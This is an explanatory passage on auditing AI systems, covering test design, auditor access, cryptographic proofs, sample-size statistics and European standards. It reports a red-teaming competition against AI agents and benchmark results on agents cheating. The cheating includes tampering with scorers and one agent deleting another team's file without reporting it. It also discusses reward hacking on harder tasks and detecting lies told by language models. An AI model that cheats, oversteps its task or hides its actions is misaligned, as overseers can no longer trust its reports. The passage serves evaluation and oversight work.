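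The audit criteria determine which tests the auditor runs. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, a report on testing learned systems by ETSI, a European standards body, includes metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security. It also recommends risk-based testing, in which the tester spends the most effort where a failure would do the most harm. Galdon Clavell recommends that the auditor first map the whole process around the model, because a model that performs well in the laboratory can still do harm in use. A map of the hiring process would show that recruiters stop reading at rank 100, so errors near that rank matter much more than the average error over all 2,000 applications.

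The auditor should also check that a test can detect the fault it is meant to find. For example, the auditor can take a set of recorded scores, subtract 20 points from everyone in group A, and run the fairness test on the altered scores. If the altered scores also pass, the test can't be relied on to detect bias against group A.

While the tests run, the auditor logs every input, output and setting, including those of failed runs. The report on the ranking model might then read:

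> Version 3, with the standard file converter, met the 80% criterion in one round of 2,000 applications for office jobs. The lower rate was 82% of the higher. The auditor chose the round and saw only the scores. All the applications were in English.

### One test for each of five properties

To test *robustness*, the auditor can extend the file-format check described earlier. For each application ranked 51 to 150, the auditor makes one copy in another format, one with a few typing errors, and one with its sections in a different order. The auditor then replaces the original in the pool with each copy in turn and counts how often the applicant moves into or out of the top 100. The test uses applications near the cut-off because most of the 2,000 rank far from it, so a random sample would make almost any model look robust. The test covers only these three kinds of change, and a model that gives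 every copy of an application the same wrong score will still pass.

A common *security* test is to let people attack the system. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a public competition in which participants tried to trigger 44 harmful behaviours in AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded, a rate of about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed is about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A low success rate is also no evidence of how well the system would resist attacks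 that people invent later.

For *privacy*, the auditor can try to work out whose data the vendor used for training, which is known as membership inference. The auditor scores 1,000 applications from the training data and 1,000 comparable ones from the held-out data, then notes how closely each score matches the recruiter's recorded decision. Models tend to fit their training examples more closely, so the auditor guesses that the closest matches came from the training data. Random guessing would be right half the time, but an overall accuracy of 51% doesn't show that everyone's privacy is protected. If the auditor is right about 19 of the 20 closest matches, the model exposes a few people badly. A better attack might also guess more accurately, and no result of this test can show that the vendor had a right to keep the applications.

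An auditor can check *fairness* by comparing error rates between groups. Mökander describes a well-known study by Buolamwini and Gebru of systems that classify photographs of faces by gender. The systems were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. To find such a gap, the auditor has to compare groups defined by both gender and skin tone. Suppose four groups of equal size have error rates of 2% for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, and 10% for darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. Men and women then both have an error rate of 6%, and so do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, so comparing by gender or skin tone alone shows no difference. If an audit finds no gap, that result applies only to the groups the auditor compared.

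*Explainability* tests compare an explanation with what the model does. Suppose the ranking software shows recruiters the three items in each CV that raised its score most. For 200 applications, the auditor deletes those three items from one copy of the CV and three random items from another. If deleting the listed items lowers the score by 12 points on average and deleting random items lowers it by 2, the explanations identify items that affect the score. They may still leave out other factors, such as the applicant's postcode, and the test does not show whether recruiters understand them.

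### What queries, parameters and documents allow

An auditor's access limits which tests they can run. The table below lists the kinds of access that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes, with examples for the ranking model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Submit paired applications with different names |
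| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an output | Search for weak points by watching small changes in the model's confidence |
| White-box | All parameters and internal values, and the ability to train the model further | Calculate which small edits to a CV would raise its score most |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the vendor's own test results | Check whether past recruiters invited fewer people from one group |

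White-box access includes everything in the two rows above it. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor who has read every document may still be unable to run the model.

Parameters make some tests much faster. Suppose the model represents an application as 5,000 numbers, x₁ to x₅₀₀₀, and gives it the score f(x). An auditor with the parameters can calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change for a tiny change in each number, in a single pass through the model. An auditor limited to queries has to estimate each part separately, by increasing one number by a small amount δ and computing

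(f(x with xᵢ increased by δ) − f(x)) / δ.

This takes 5,001 queries for one application and only works if the auditor can alter the numbers directly. With white-box access, the auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which can reveal harmful abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed.

Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on queries, and gave several reasons why queries were not enough. There are too many possible inputs to test, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks to try. Queries do not let the auditor study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. And a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased.

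*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least queries, because they provide evidence about the specific system under examination, whatever its internals. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since queries can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper goes too far in treating query results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. They won't match if the developer gives auditors different answers from those customers get, or if the model behaves differently when tested.

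Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform audits, and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it got, and how much of the audited model it could access.

In the first task, the probes estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small models trained for the purpose. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Access to internal values reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap is a property of the outputs.

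In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the probability that a probe would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score behind each prediction raised this probability by 0.08, and the model's last internal layer added another 0.06. The layer closest to the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details that later layers lose.

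The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. On the same scale, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. But probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, and more access sometimes made those results worse.

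The case for deeper access is therefore strong when the auditor suspects deception, and weaker when the auditor only wants to measure a gap in outcomes. An auditor comparing selection rates for the ranking model would do better to obtain more applications than to negotiate for months for the parameters. But the models in the first two tasks had only five input features, far fewer than a real CV would need. Some of the published results also show the best of 64 runs, so they overstate how well the probes usually perform. The dishonest developer in the simulation handed over genuine internal values from the wrong input, and a developer who forged the values might be harder to catch.

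According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide whether outside auditors can access the most capable models, and access beyond queries is "highly limited". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more secretive about their data and models. Casper and colleagues propose compromises, such as letting auditors run any analysis on the company's servers without letting them copy the parameters, or having them work in a secure research facility.

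### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography offers another way to audit a system whose details are secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues built a framework for using such proofs in audits (*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, 2025).

The vendor of the ranking model would first publish a commitment, a string that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. The auditor would supply the 2,000 test applications and the recruiters' ratings only after that, because a vendor that had them earlier could adjust the model to fit them. The vendor would then run the model and announce the result, for example that 45 well-qualified people from group A and 55 from group B reached the top 100.

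To prove this, the vendor's software rewrites the whole calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime p. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement to be proved as

C(x, w) = y

Here C is the calculation, x is what both sides know (the applications, the ratings and the commitment), w is the secret set of parameters, and y is the announced result. C also checks that w matches the commitment. Some steps in neural networks, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are not additions or multiplications. For these, the vendor proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

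The auditor can check the proof without repeating the calculation. The vendor encodes the intermediate results as polynomials, and the auditor's software checks them at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, so if the software picks a point at random from p possible points, a false polynomial passes the check with probability at most d/p. If d is a million and p is about 10⁷⁶, that probability is negligible.

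The proof establishes that the committed model produced that result on those applications, but not that employers receive the same model. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran their engines differently during emissions tests. A vendor could similarly commit to a fair model and sell another. Proving every live score would close this gap but would take a great deal of computation. A method by Guo and colleagues takes less because it proves only a random sample. If the vendor used a different model for 1% of applications, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

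The proof also cannot correct the inputs to the calculation. If the recruiters' ratings are prejudiced, the proven result will be misleading. The method applies only to statements that a computer can calculate, so it cannot show whether anyone reads applicants' complaints. Scaramuzza and colleagues think full proofs suit occasional audits on demand better than continuous monitoring. They tested their framework on models for tabular data and on a compact image classifier, so it is still unclear what computing resources it would need for the largest language models.

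### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is a current example of outside testing. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

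Gray Swan tested 20 models and published the average share of runs in which each one cheated. These are nine of them:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
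| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Agents that behave differently can also have the same average. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 gets 4%, and so does one that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A buyer should therefore look at the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

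Cheating is difficult to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) says that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so it plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one. AISI used an AI monitor to check the records of its own tests for cheating. Because the monitor may miss cases, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

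A low rate of cheating may not carry over to harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find. Good behaviour in one respect doesn't guarantee it in another. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but, as Faisal reports, were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

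Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Auditors have no accepted limit for deciding which of these rates pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a more basic problem: researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Any limit would also have to depend on how the system is used. If a company gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day and it cheated at the measured rate, it would cheat on 80 of them. That might be tolerable for drafting meeting notes, but not for paying invoices. Without a limit set in advance, the tracker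 is an independent evaluation and not an audit.

### Auditing the ranking model both ways

Singapore released AI Verify, a toolkit that combines technical tests with process checks, as open-source software in 2023. The process checks then covered eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the well-being of society and the environment. Only fairness, explainability and robustness also had technical tests. A company could therefore address security with documents alone, even though security tests exist. AI Verify set no pass marks, and companies could run it themselves, so its reports have the same standing in an external audit as a completed ALTAI questionnaire.

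Suppose two auditors examine the ranking model for fairness, one by each method.

| | Process audit | Technical audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The vendor compares groups before every release and answers applicants' complaints | Well-qualified applicants from A and B reach the top 100 at similar rates, the lower at least 80% of the higher |
| Evidence | Release log, test reports, complaints file and interviews | Scores for 2,000 applications and two recruiters' ratings |
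| Coverage | All releases in the past year | Version 3 in one hiring round |

Suppose version 3 passes the test: the top 100 includes 45 of the 100 well-qualified applicants from A and 55 of the 100 from B. In the complaints file, the process auditor finds 31 unanswered messages from blind people who could not complete the online form with a screen reader. The test could not have detected this because these people never managed to apply, so they are not among the 2,000.

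Suppose instead that the vendor's records are in order. Its policy is to compare selection rates before each release, and the report for version 3 shows a rate of 5% in both groups. The process auditor finds that the vendor followed its policy and answered every complaint. But the model fails the technical audit because, as in the earlier example of equal selection rates, the top 100 contains only 25 of the well-qualified applicants from A and 75 of those from B. The process auditor might have asked why the policy relied on selection rates, but could not have learned the size of the gap from the vendor's files.

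Both auditors can also miss the same fault. Suppose group A has 140 well-qualified applicants, but the two recruiters share a prejudice against career breaks and overlook 40 of these applicants. The process auditor confirms that the recruiters worked independently and saw neither names nor scores. The technical auditor counts 45 out of 100 for group A and 55 out of 100 for group B, and passes the model. The true rate for A is 45 out of 140, or 32%, which is only 58% of the rate for B. An employer could discover this by hiring some people from below rank 100 and seeing how well they do the job, but neither auditor can demand that.

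## Setting and testing a minimum performance requirement

A minimum performance requirement is the worst measured result a system can have and still pass. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company in Vienna, and the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz have worked together since 2019 on a way to set and test such requirements. They call a system functionally trustworthy if statistical tests show that it works well enough in the situations it is meant for. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argues for this approach. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners based on it.

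### Domain, requirement and test

Functional trustworthiness has three parts: a definition of the application domain that lets an outsider draw random cases from it, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent random cases from the domain.

The domain definition covers the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs, and the procedure for drawing test cases. For the model that ranks job applicants, the intended use might be hiring for office jobs in Ireland, and the inputs might have to be English-language applications in PDF format. The procedure might be to pick one of the vendor's customers at random, then one of its hiring rounds, then one application from that round. This gives every employer the same weight, so an applicant to a large employer is less likely to be in the sample than an applicant to a small one.

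How the auditor draws the test cases can change the measured accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the auditor draws equal numbers of each colour, a system that is perfect on blue parts still needs 60% accuracy on red ones to reach 80% overall. Readers therefore need to know how the auditor chose the cases to interpret a reported accuracy.

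No written description can define a domain with mathematical precision, so two careful readers may disagree about whether a scanned PDF belongs in it. Schweighofer and colleagues define the domain as whatever an average informed user would take the description to mean. They adapt this standard from product liability law, where courts consider what an average consumer would understand.

The minimum requirements come from a risk analysis. In ordinary engineering, the likelihood of a failure is largely given, and the analyst works out whether the resulting risk is tolerable. Nessler and colleagues reverse this for learned systems, so that the developer first sets the highest acceptable likelihood of each harmful failure, which the model must then meet.

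The test cases must not influence training, even indirectly through what the engineers know about them, so Nessler and colleagues reject a permanent official test set. Researchers can use such a set to compare methods, but once a certificate depends on it, some of its contents will leak into training.

Testing a system on random cases does not show how it handles deliberate attacks, because attackers choose inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use. The catalogue requires separate tests for attacks and for inputs from outside the domain. Chat assistants are even harder to test. Nessler and colleagues think an auditor could test answers to typical first prompts, but not everything a determined user might eventually get the system to produce.

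### The catalogue and the faults its auditors find

The catalogue has three pillars. "Secure Software Development" covers topics such as testing, updates and access control, though systems with serious security risks also need certification under a dedicated security standard. "Ethics & Data Privacy" covers data protection, accessibility and whether anyone should build the system at all. The core pillar is "Functional Requirements", whose 13 sections run from defining the system's task through data collection, training and testing to operation and documentation.

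For each of these 13 sections, Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have met. The most important for a statistical test are these:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Developers put images from one video into both the training data and the test data | The model recognises what it has already seen, so the result is too good |
| Poor domain definition | Developers train and test on data from German-speaking countries, then sell the system across Europe | The result does not apply to most of the places where people use the system |
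| Neglected bias | The data under-represents some groups, or developers overlook a systematic weakness because the average score is good | A good average hides a group for which the system works badly |
| No control for drift | Nobody checks whether the inputs, or their relation to the correct answers, have changed since the test | The result goes out of date without anyone noticing |

The auditors also found test sets too small to support any conclusion, and machine learning systems doing jobs that a few simple rules could have done. Schweighofer and colleagues do not report how many audits had each fault, so auditors can use the list to decide what to look for, but not to judge how common each fault is.

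Drift is hard to control because measuring accuracy in use requires the correct answers, which may be slow or expensive to get. Inputs are easier to watch. Suppose the correct answer for any given input stays the same, but the mix of inputs changes from a distribution p to a distribution q. The error rate of a model f then satisfies

|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q)

where d(p, q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of inputs. If the factory goes from 20% red parts to 50%, the distance is 0.3, so accuracy can change by at most 30 points. The system that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong would suffer the full loss, from 80% to 50%. One that works equally well on both colours would lose nothing. A change in the inputs is therefore a reason to check some fresh cases by hand, and not proof that the system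 has become worse.

### How many cases a test needs

Chance affects every test on a sample. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that must be right more than 90% of the time and gets 94 of 100 test cases right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit, so the system fails. If it gets 188 of 200 cases right, the measured accuracy is still 94%, but the probability drops to 3.2% and the system passes.

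When failures should be rare, the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Let q be the true failure rate. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q for small q, the bound is roughly 3/n. An auditor who sees no failures in 100 cases can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

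Suppose the ranking software may lose or scramble part of fewer than 1% of applications. The auditor needs the smallest number of cases, n, for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is 299. If the limit is 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995. Cutting the permitted failure rate tenfold requires about ten times as many cases.

A test that allows no failures is hard on good systems. Software that scrambles one application in 200 is twice as good as the 1% limit requires, but it would get through 299 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. The auditor can allow one failure if the sample is larger. The condition is then

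(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

and for q = 1% it takes 473 cases. The table gives the chance of passing for systems with two different true failure rates.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. An auditor who plans for 299 cases but extends the test to 473 if one failure appears would pass a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

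### When every group must pass

A system with an overall failure rate below 1% may still fail much more often for a small group. If the auditor divides applicants by two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands, there are 40 groups to test. Testing each against the 1% limit takes 40 × 299 = 11,960 applications. If it takes five minutes to compare each application with the original file, the work grows from 25 hours to about 1,000.

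Finding the cases may be harder than checking them. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a simple random sample would need about 29,900 applications to include 299 of its members. The auditor can sample each group separately, but only if the vendor knows which applicants belong to which group. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that balancing a test set on several characteristics at once takes a very large dataset. Developers often balance each characteristic separately, so the set may have the right share of women and the right share of black people but very few black women.

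A good system is also unlikely to pass so many tests. Software that fails on one application in 1,000 in every group has a 74% chance of passing any one test without a failure, but almost no chance of passing all 40. Even with 473 applications per group and one failure allowed in each, its chance of passing all 40 is about 3%.

If falling short of the requirement for one group is enough to fail the whole system, the auditor can test every group at the usual 5% level, because a system that falls short for any group still has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the auditor instead certifies each of the 40 groups separately, there are 40 chances of a mistake. The Bonferroni correction, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group then needs 666 failure-free cases, or 26,640 in all.

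The auditor can reduce the number of test cases by setting a looser limit for each group than for the system as a whole. Showing that a group's failure rate is below 5% takes 59 failure-free cases, so 40 groups need 2,360. The auditor should then report both limits, because the system-wide limit alone would overstate the assurance for an applicant from a small group.

### Testing again until something passes

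A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test. If its vendor can try ten times, each time on a fresh sample, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An honest vendor can produce the same effect by releasing twelve versions a year and having each one tested, if none of the changes improves the system.

Each new version of a system has to be tested again, because a pass applies only to the version the auditor tested. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to limit the chance of wrongly passing any version in a series to 5%. One is *fixed sequence testing*, in which the auditor tests each version at the full 5% level and ends the series at the first failure. An inadequate version can then pass only if the first inadequate one does, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

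The *fallback procedure* is less strict, since the auditor can still test later versions after one fails. The auditor divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance, for example 2.5% for version 1, 1.5% for version 2 and 1% for version 3. Version 1 then needs 368 failure-free cases to show a rate below 1%. If it passes, its share carries over, so version 2 can use 4% and needs 321 cases. If it fails, version 2 has only its own 1.5% and needs 418 cases.

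Both methods depend on a complete record of attempts. A vendor that fails with one auditor can go to another, or rename the product and start a new series. An audit report should therefore state how many times the system has been tested against the same requirement, by any auditor, including failed attempts. The auditor also needs new test cases each time, because the vendor may have fixed the system only for the old ones.

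### What counts as one trial

All these calculations assume independent cases, so the auditor has to define what counts as a single trial. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known pneumonia-detection model trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from only 30,805 patients. Its developers first split the images at random, which put some patients in both the training and the validation data. When they later kept each patient's images together, performance was worse. Within a test set, ten images of one patient are also not ten independent trials, because whatever causes an error on one may cause errors on all ten.

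The definition of a trial also determines what counts as a failure. If the ranking software scrambles 1% of applications, each applicant has a 99% chance of a correct reading. But a hiring round with 2,000 applications will have about 20 scrambled ones, so if a trial is a whole round and any scrambled application makes it a failure, the software will fail nearly every trial.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this choice matters for current language models. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers had every model answer every question six times, and from these answers they estimated how often a single answer is right and how often a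 model would be right all 16 times if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

| Model | Single answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. With a minimum of 95%, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass if each answer counted as a trial but fail if each family did. Counting single answers is sensible for someone who asks occasional questions and checks the replies. Counting families is stricter and suits a company that wants to automate a routine task and leave it unattended.

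If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Six answers to one question are therefore not six independent cases, so an auditor who needs 299 cases has to find 299 different ones rather than ask 50 questions six times each.

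Under the Austrian standard, the exam does not count as a test of any application domain. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly, so the error rates do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. The gap between the two columns is still good evidence that a single-answer score can be a poor guide to consistency.

### Choosing the acceptable failure rate

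Human performance is an obvious standard, but its level depends on which people are tested and on which tasks. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in *Humanity's First Exam* after Kelly and colleagues had removed those that fewer than three in four people could answer. Before that, the figure was 80.3%, so selecting the questions raised the "human level" by about ten points.

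Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use melanoma-detection software to show how the minimum performance requirement depends on a system's role. If the software replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, they would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only adds to what a general practitioner notices in other patients, lower performance may be enough. They also give reasons to demand more of a machine than of the procedure it replaces. For example, patients may find its decisions harder to contest.

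Comparing the system with an existing product or procedure is practical because the auditor can test both on the same cases. However, a requirement set this way carries over any flaws in the existing product or procedure, and when the system does something new, there is nothing to compare it with.

The requirement must also apply to the right kind of error. One melanoma app was claimed to be 99.8% accurate. If two in every 1,000 users have a melanoma, software that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate. A useful requirement would set a minimum share of melanomas that the app must find and a separate limit on false alarms.

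Starting from the expected harm avoids some of these problems. Suppose the factory with the scratch detector paints 100,000 parts a year and scratches 2% of them. Each scratched part that reaches a customer costs the company €50, and it can accept losing €1,000 a year. That allows 20 misses among 2,000 scratched parts, a miss rate of 1%. To test this requirement, the auditor needs 299 scratched parts, and the system must find every scratch. Collecting them from ordinary production would require inspecting about 15,000 parts.

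This method becomes difficult when the harm is severe. If a miss could kill someone and the acceptable rate is one in 100,000, the test needs almost 300,000 cases without a failure. Nessler and colleagues consider large samples inevitable for many applications, but they would let auditors draw more cases from critical situations or use some artificial cases if there is a mathematical justification for doing so. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely partly on other safeguards, such as a second system or a person who checks the result.

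Someone also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, because measurement can't settle that. Schweighofer and colleagues base the strictness of the test on how much residual risk the developers are willing to bear. This is reasonable when the risk is scratched paint and the company pays for its own mistakes. But in hiring and medicine, applicants and patients bear most of the risk, so someone accountable to them should set the minimum instead of the developers.

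Legislation could set a numerical minimum for performance, but it seldom does. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must name and justify their metrics and state the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, the Act does not define what is appropriate, so the provider decides first and the authorities may later disagree.

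### Did European rule-makers give up on functional guarantees?

In 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Nessler and colleagues accused its drafters and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC of giving up on real guarantees that AI systems work. They called a procedure that creates false trust in poorly tested systems "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". The draft required extensive documentation but set no testable level of quality. It called for "sufficiently representative" data without requiring randomly drawn test cases.

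TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*, a position paper from November 2023, repeated the charge and rejected purely paper-based reviews of risky applications. According to both papers, the other side considers functional guarantees unrealistic and too complex. TÜV AUSTRIA also mentions a fear that thorough testing would lead to over-regulation. TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells such audits, replies that its own stayed within an economically justifiable scope even for complex models, but it gives no costs.

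Process requirements have a better justification than the one these critics report. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that EU product law normally states the required result and leaves the technical details to standards, so that the law does not become outdated. The standards have to cover very different uses, for which researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates. Standards bodies also tend to avoid questions of value, such as how many missed melanomas are tolerable. Like the Fraunhofer catalogue, the Austrian one sets no single number for all systems.

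The Austrian position has become more moderate. In 2023, Nessler and colleagues wrote that a trustworthy system differs from a carelessly assembled one only in how precisely its domain is defined and in the statistical test. Two years later, Schweighofer and colleagues, who include Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, called it an illusion that performance tests alone could establish a system's risks and qualities. They also want auditors to examine the design, the data and the organisation's quality management. This view is sounder because an auditor who sees only a test result cannot rule out data leakage.

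The European standards are still incomplete. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, the quality management standard had been published, but those for risk management, bias, datasets and conformity assessment were still in development. DIN lists a separate project on accuracy as having begun on 4 August 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) has clauses on test plans and on testing in real-world conditions. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Little has changed on numerical requirements since 2023, which is defensible for a standard that covers every kind of system. The complaint about random sampling is stronger, because the accuracy standard could require providers to define their domain, draw independent cases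 from it and state the probability of a wrong pass without prescribing a failure rate.

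## Why criteria are hard to specify for learned systems

Ordinary software usually comes with a written statement of what it should do, and testers derive their tests from it. For example, a program might be required to charge €5 for delivery on orders below €50 and nothing on orders of €50 or more. A tester can try one small order, one large one, and orders of €49.99 and €50.00. If the program charges for delivery on the €50.00 order, it clearly violates the rule. With learned systems, no programmer has written down such a rule. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Vertrauenswürdige KI-Anwendungen mit Foundation-Modellen entwickeln*, a Fraunhofer IAIS white paper, that conventional software quality assurance therefore falls short.

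### Examples instead of a specification

The developer of a learned system starts with examples and a training objective. In the simplest case, there are n examples, each consisting of an input x and a recorded answer y. Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average error

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

where f(x; θ) is the model's output and ℓ is the penalty for differing from the recorded answer. For the model that ranks job applicants, x is an application and y records whether a recruiter invited the applicant.

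The formula covers only the n examples. Suppose every past applicant with a long career break also lacked a recent qualification. A model that lowers scores for the break would then fit the data as well as one that lowers scores for the missing qualification. The two models would give different scores to a parent who returns to work with a new diploma, and nothing the vendor wrote down determines which score is right.

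An auditor who does not know the correct score for an applicant can still check properties that should hold whatever that score is. For example, changing the applicant's name should not change the score, and adding a relevant qualification should not lower it. But a model that gives everyone the same score has both properties, so the auditor still needs a measure of performance.

The difficulty comes from the task, not from the use of AI as such. Mock and colleagues point out that if a model writes the code for an ordinary program, developers can keep using the ordinary tests. For example, they can still test that delivery costs €5 on orders below €50, whether a person or a model wrote the program.

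### Too many possible inputs

*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) gives three reasons why neural networks are harder to audit than classical software: the number of possible inputs, the dependence on training data, and an inner structure that people cannot interpret.

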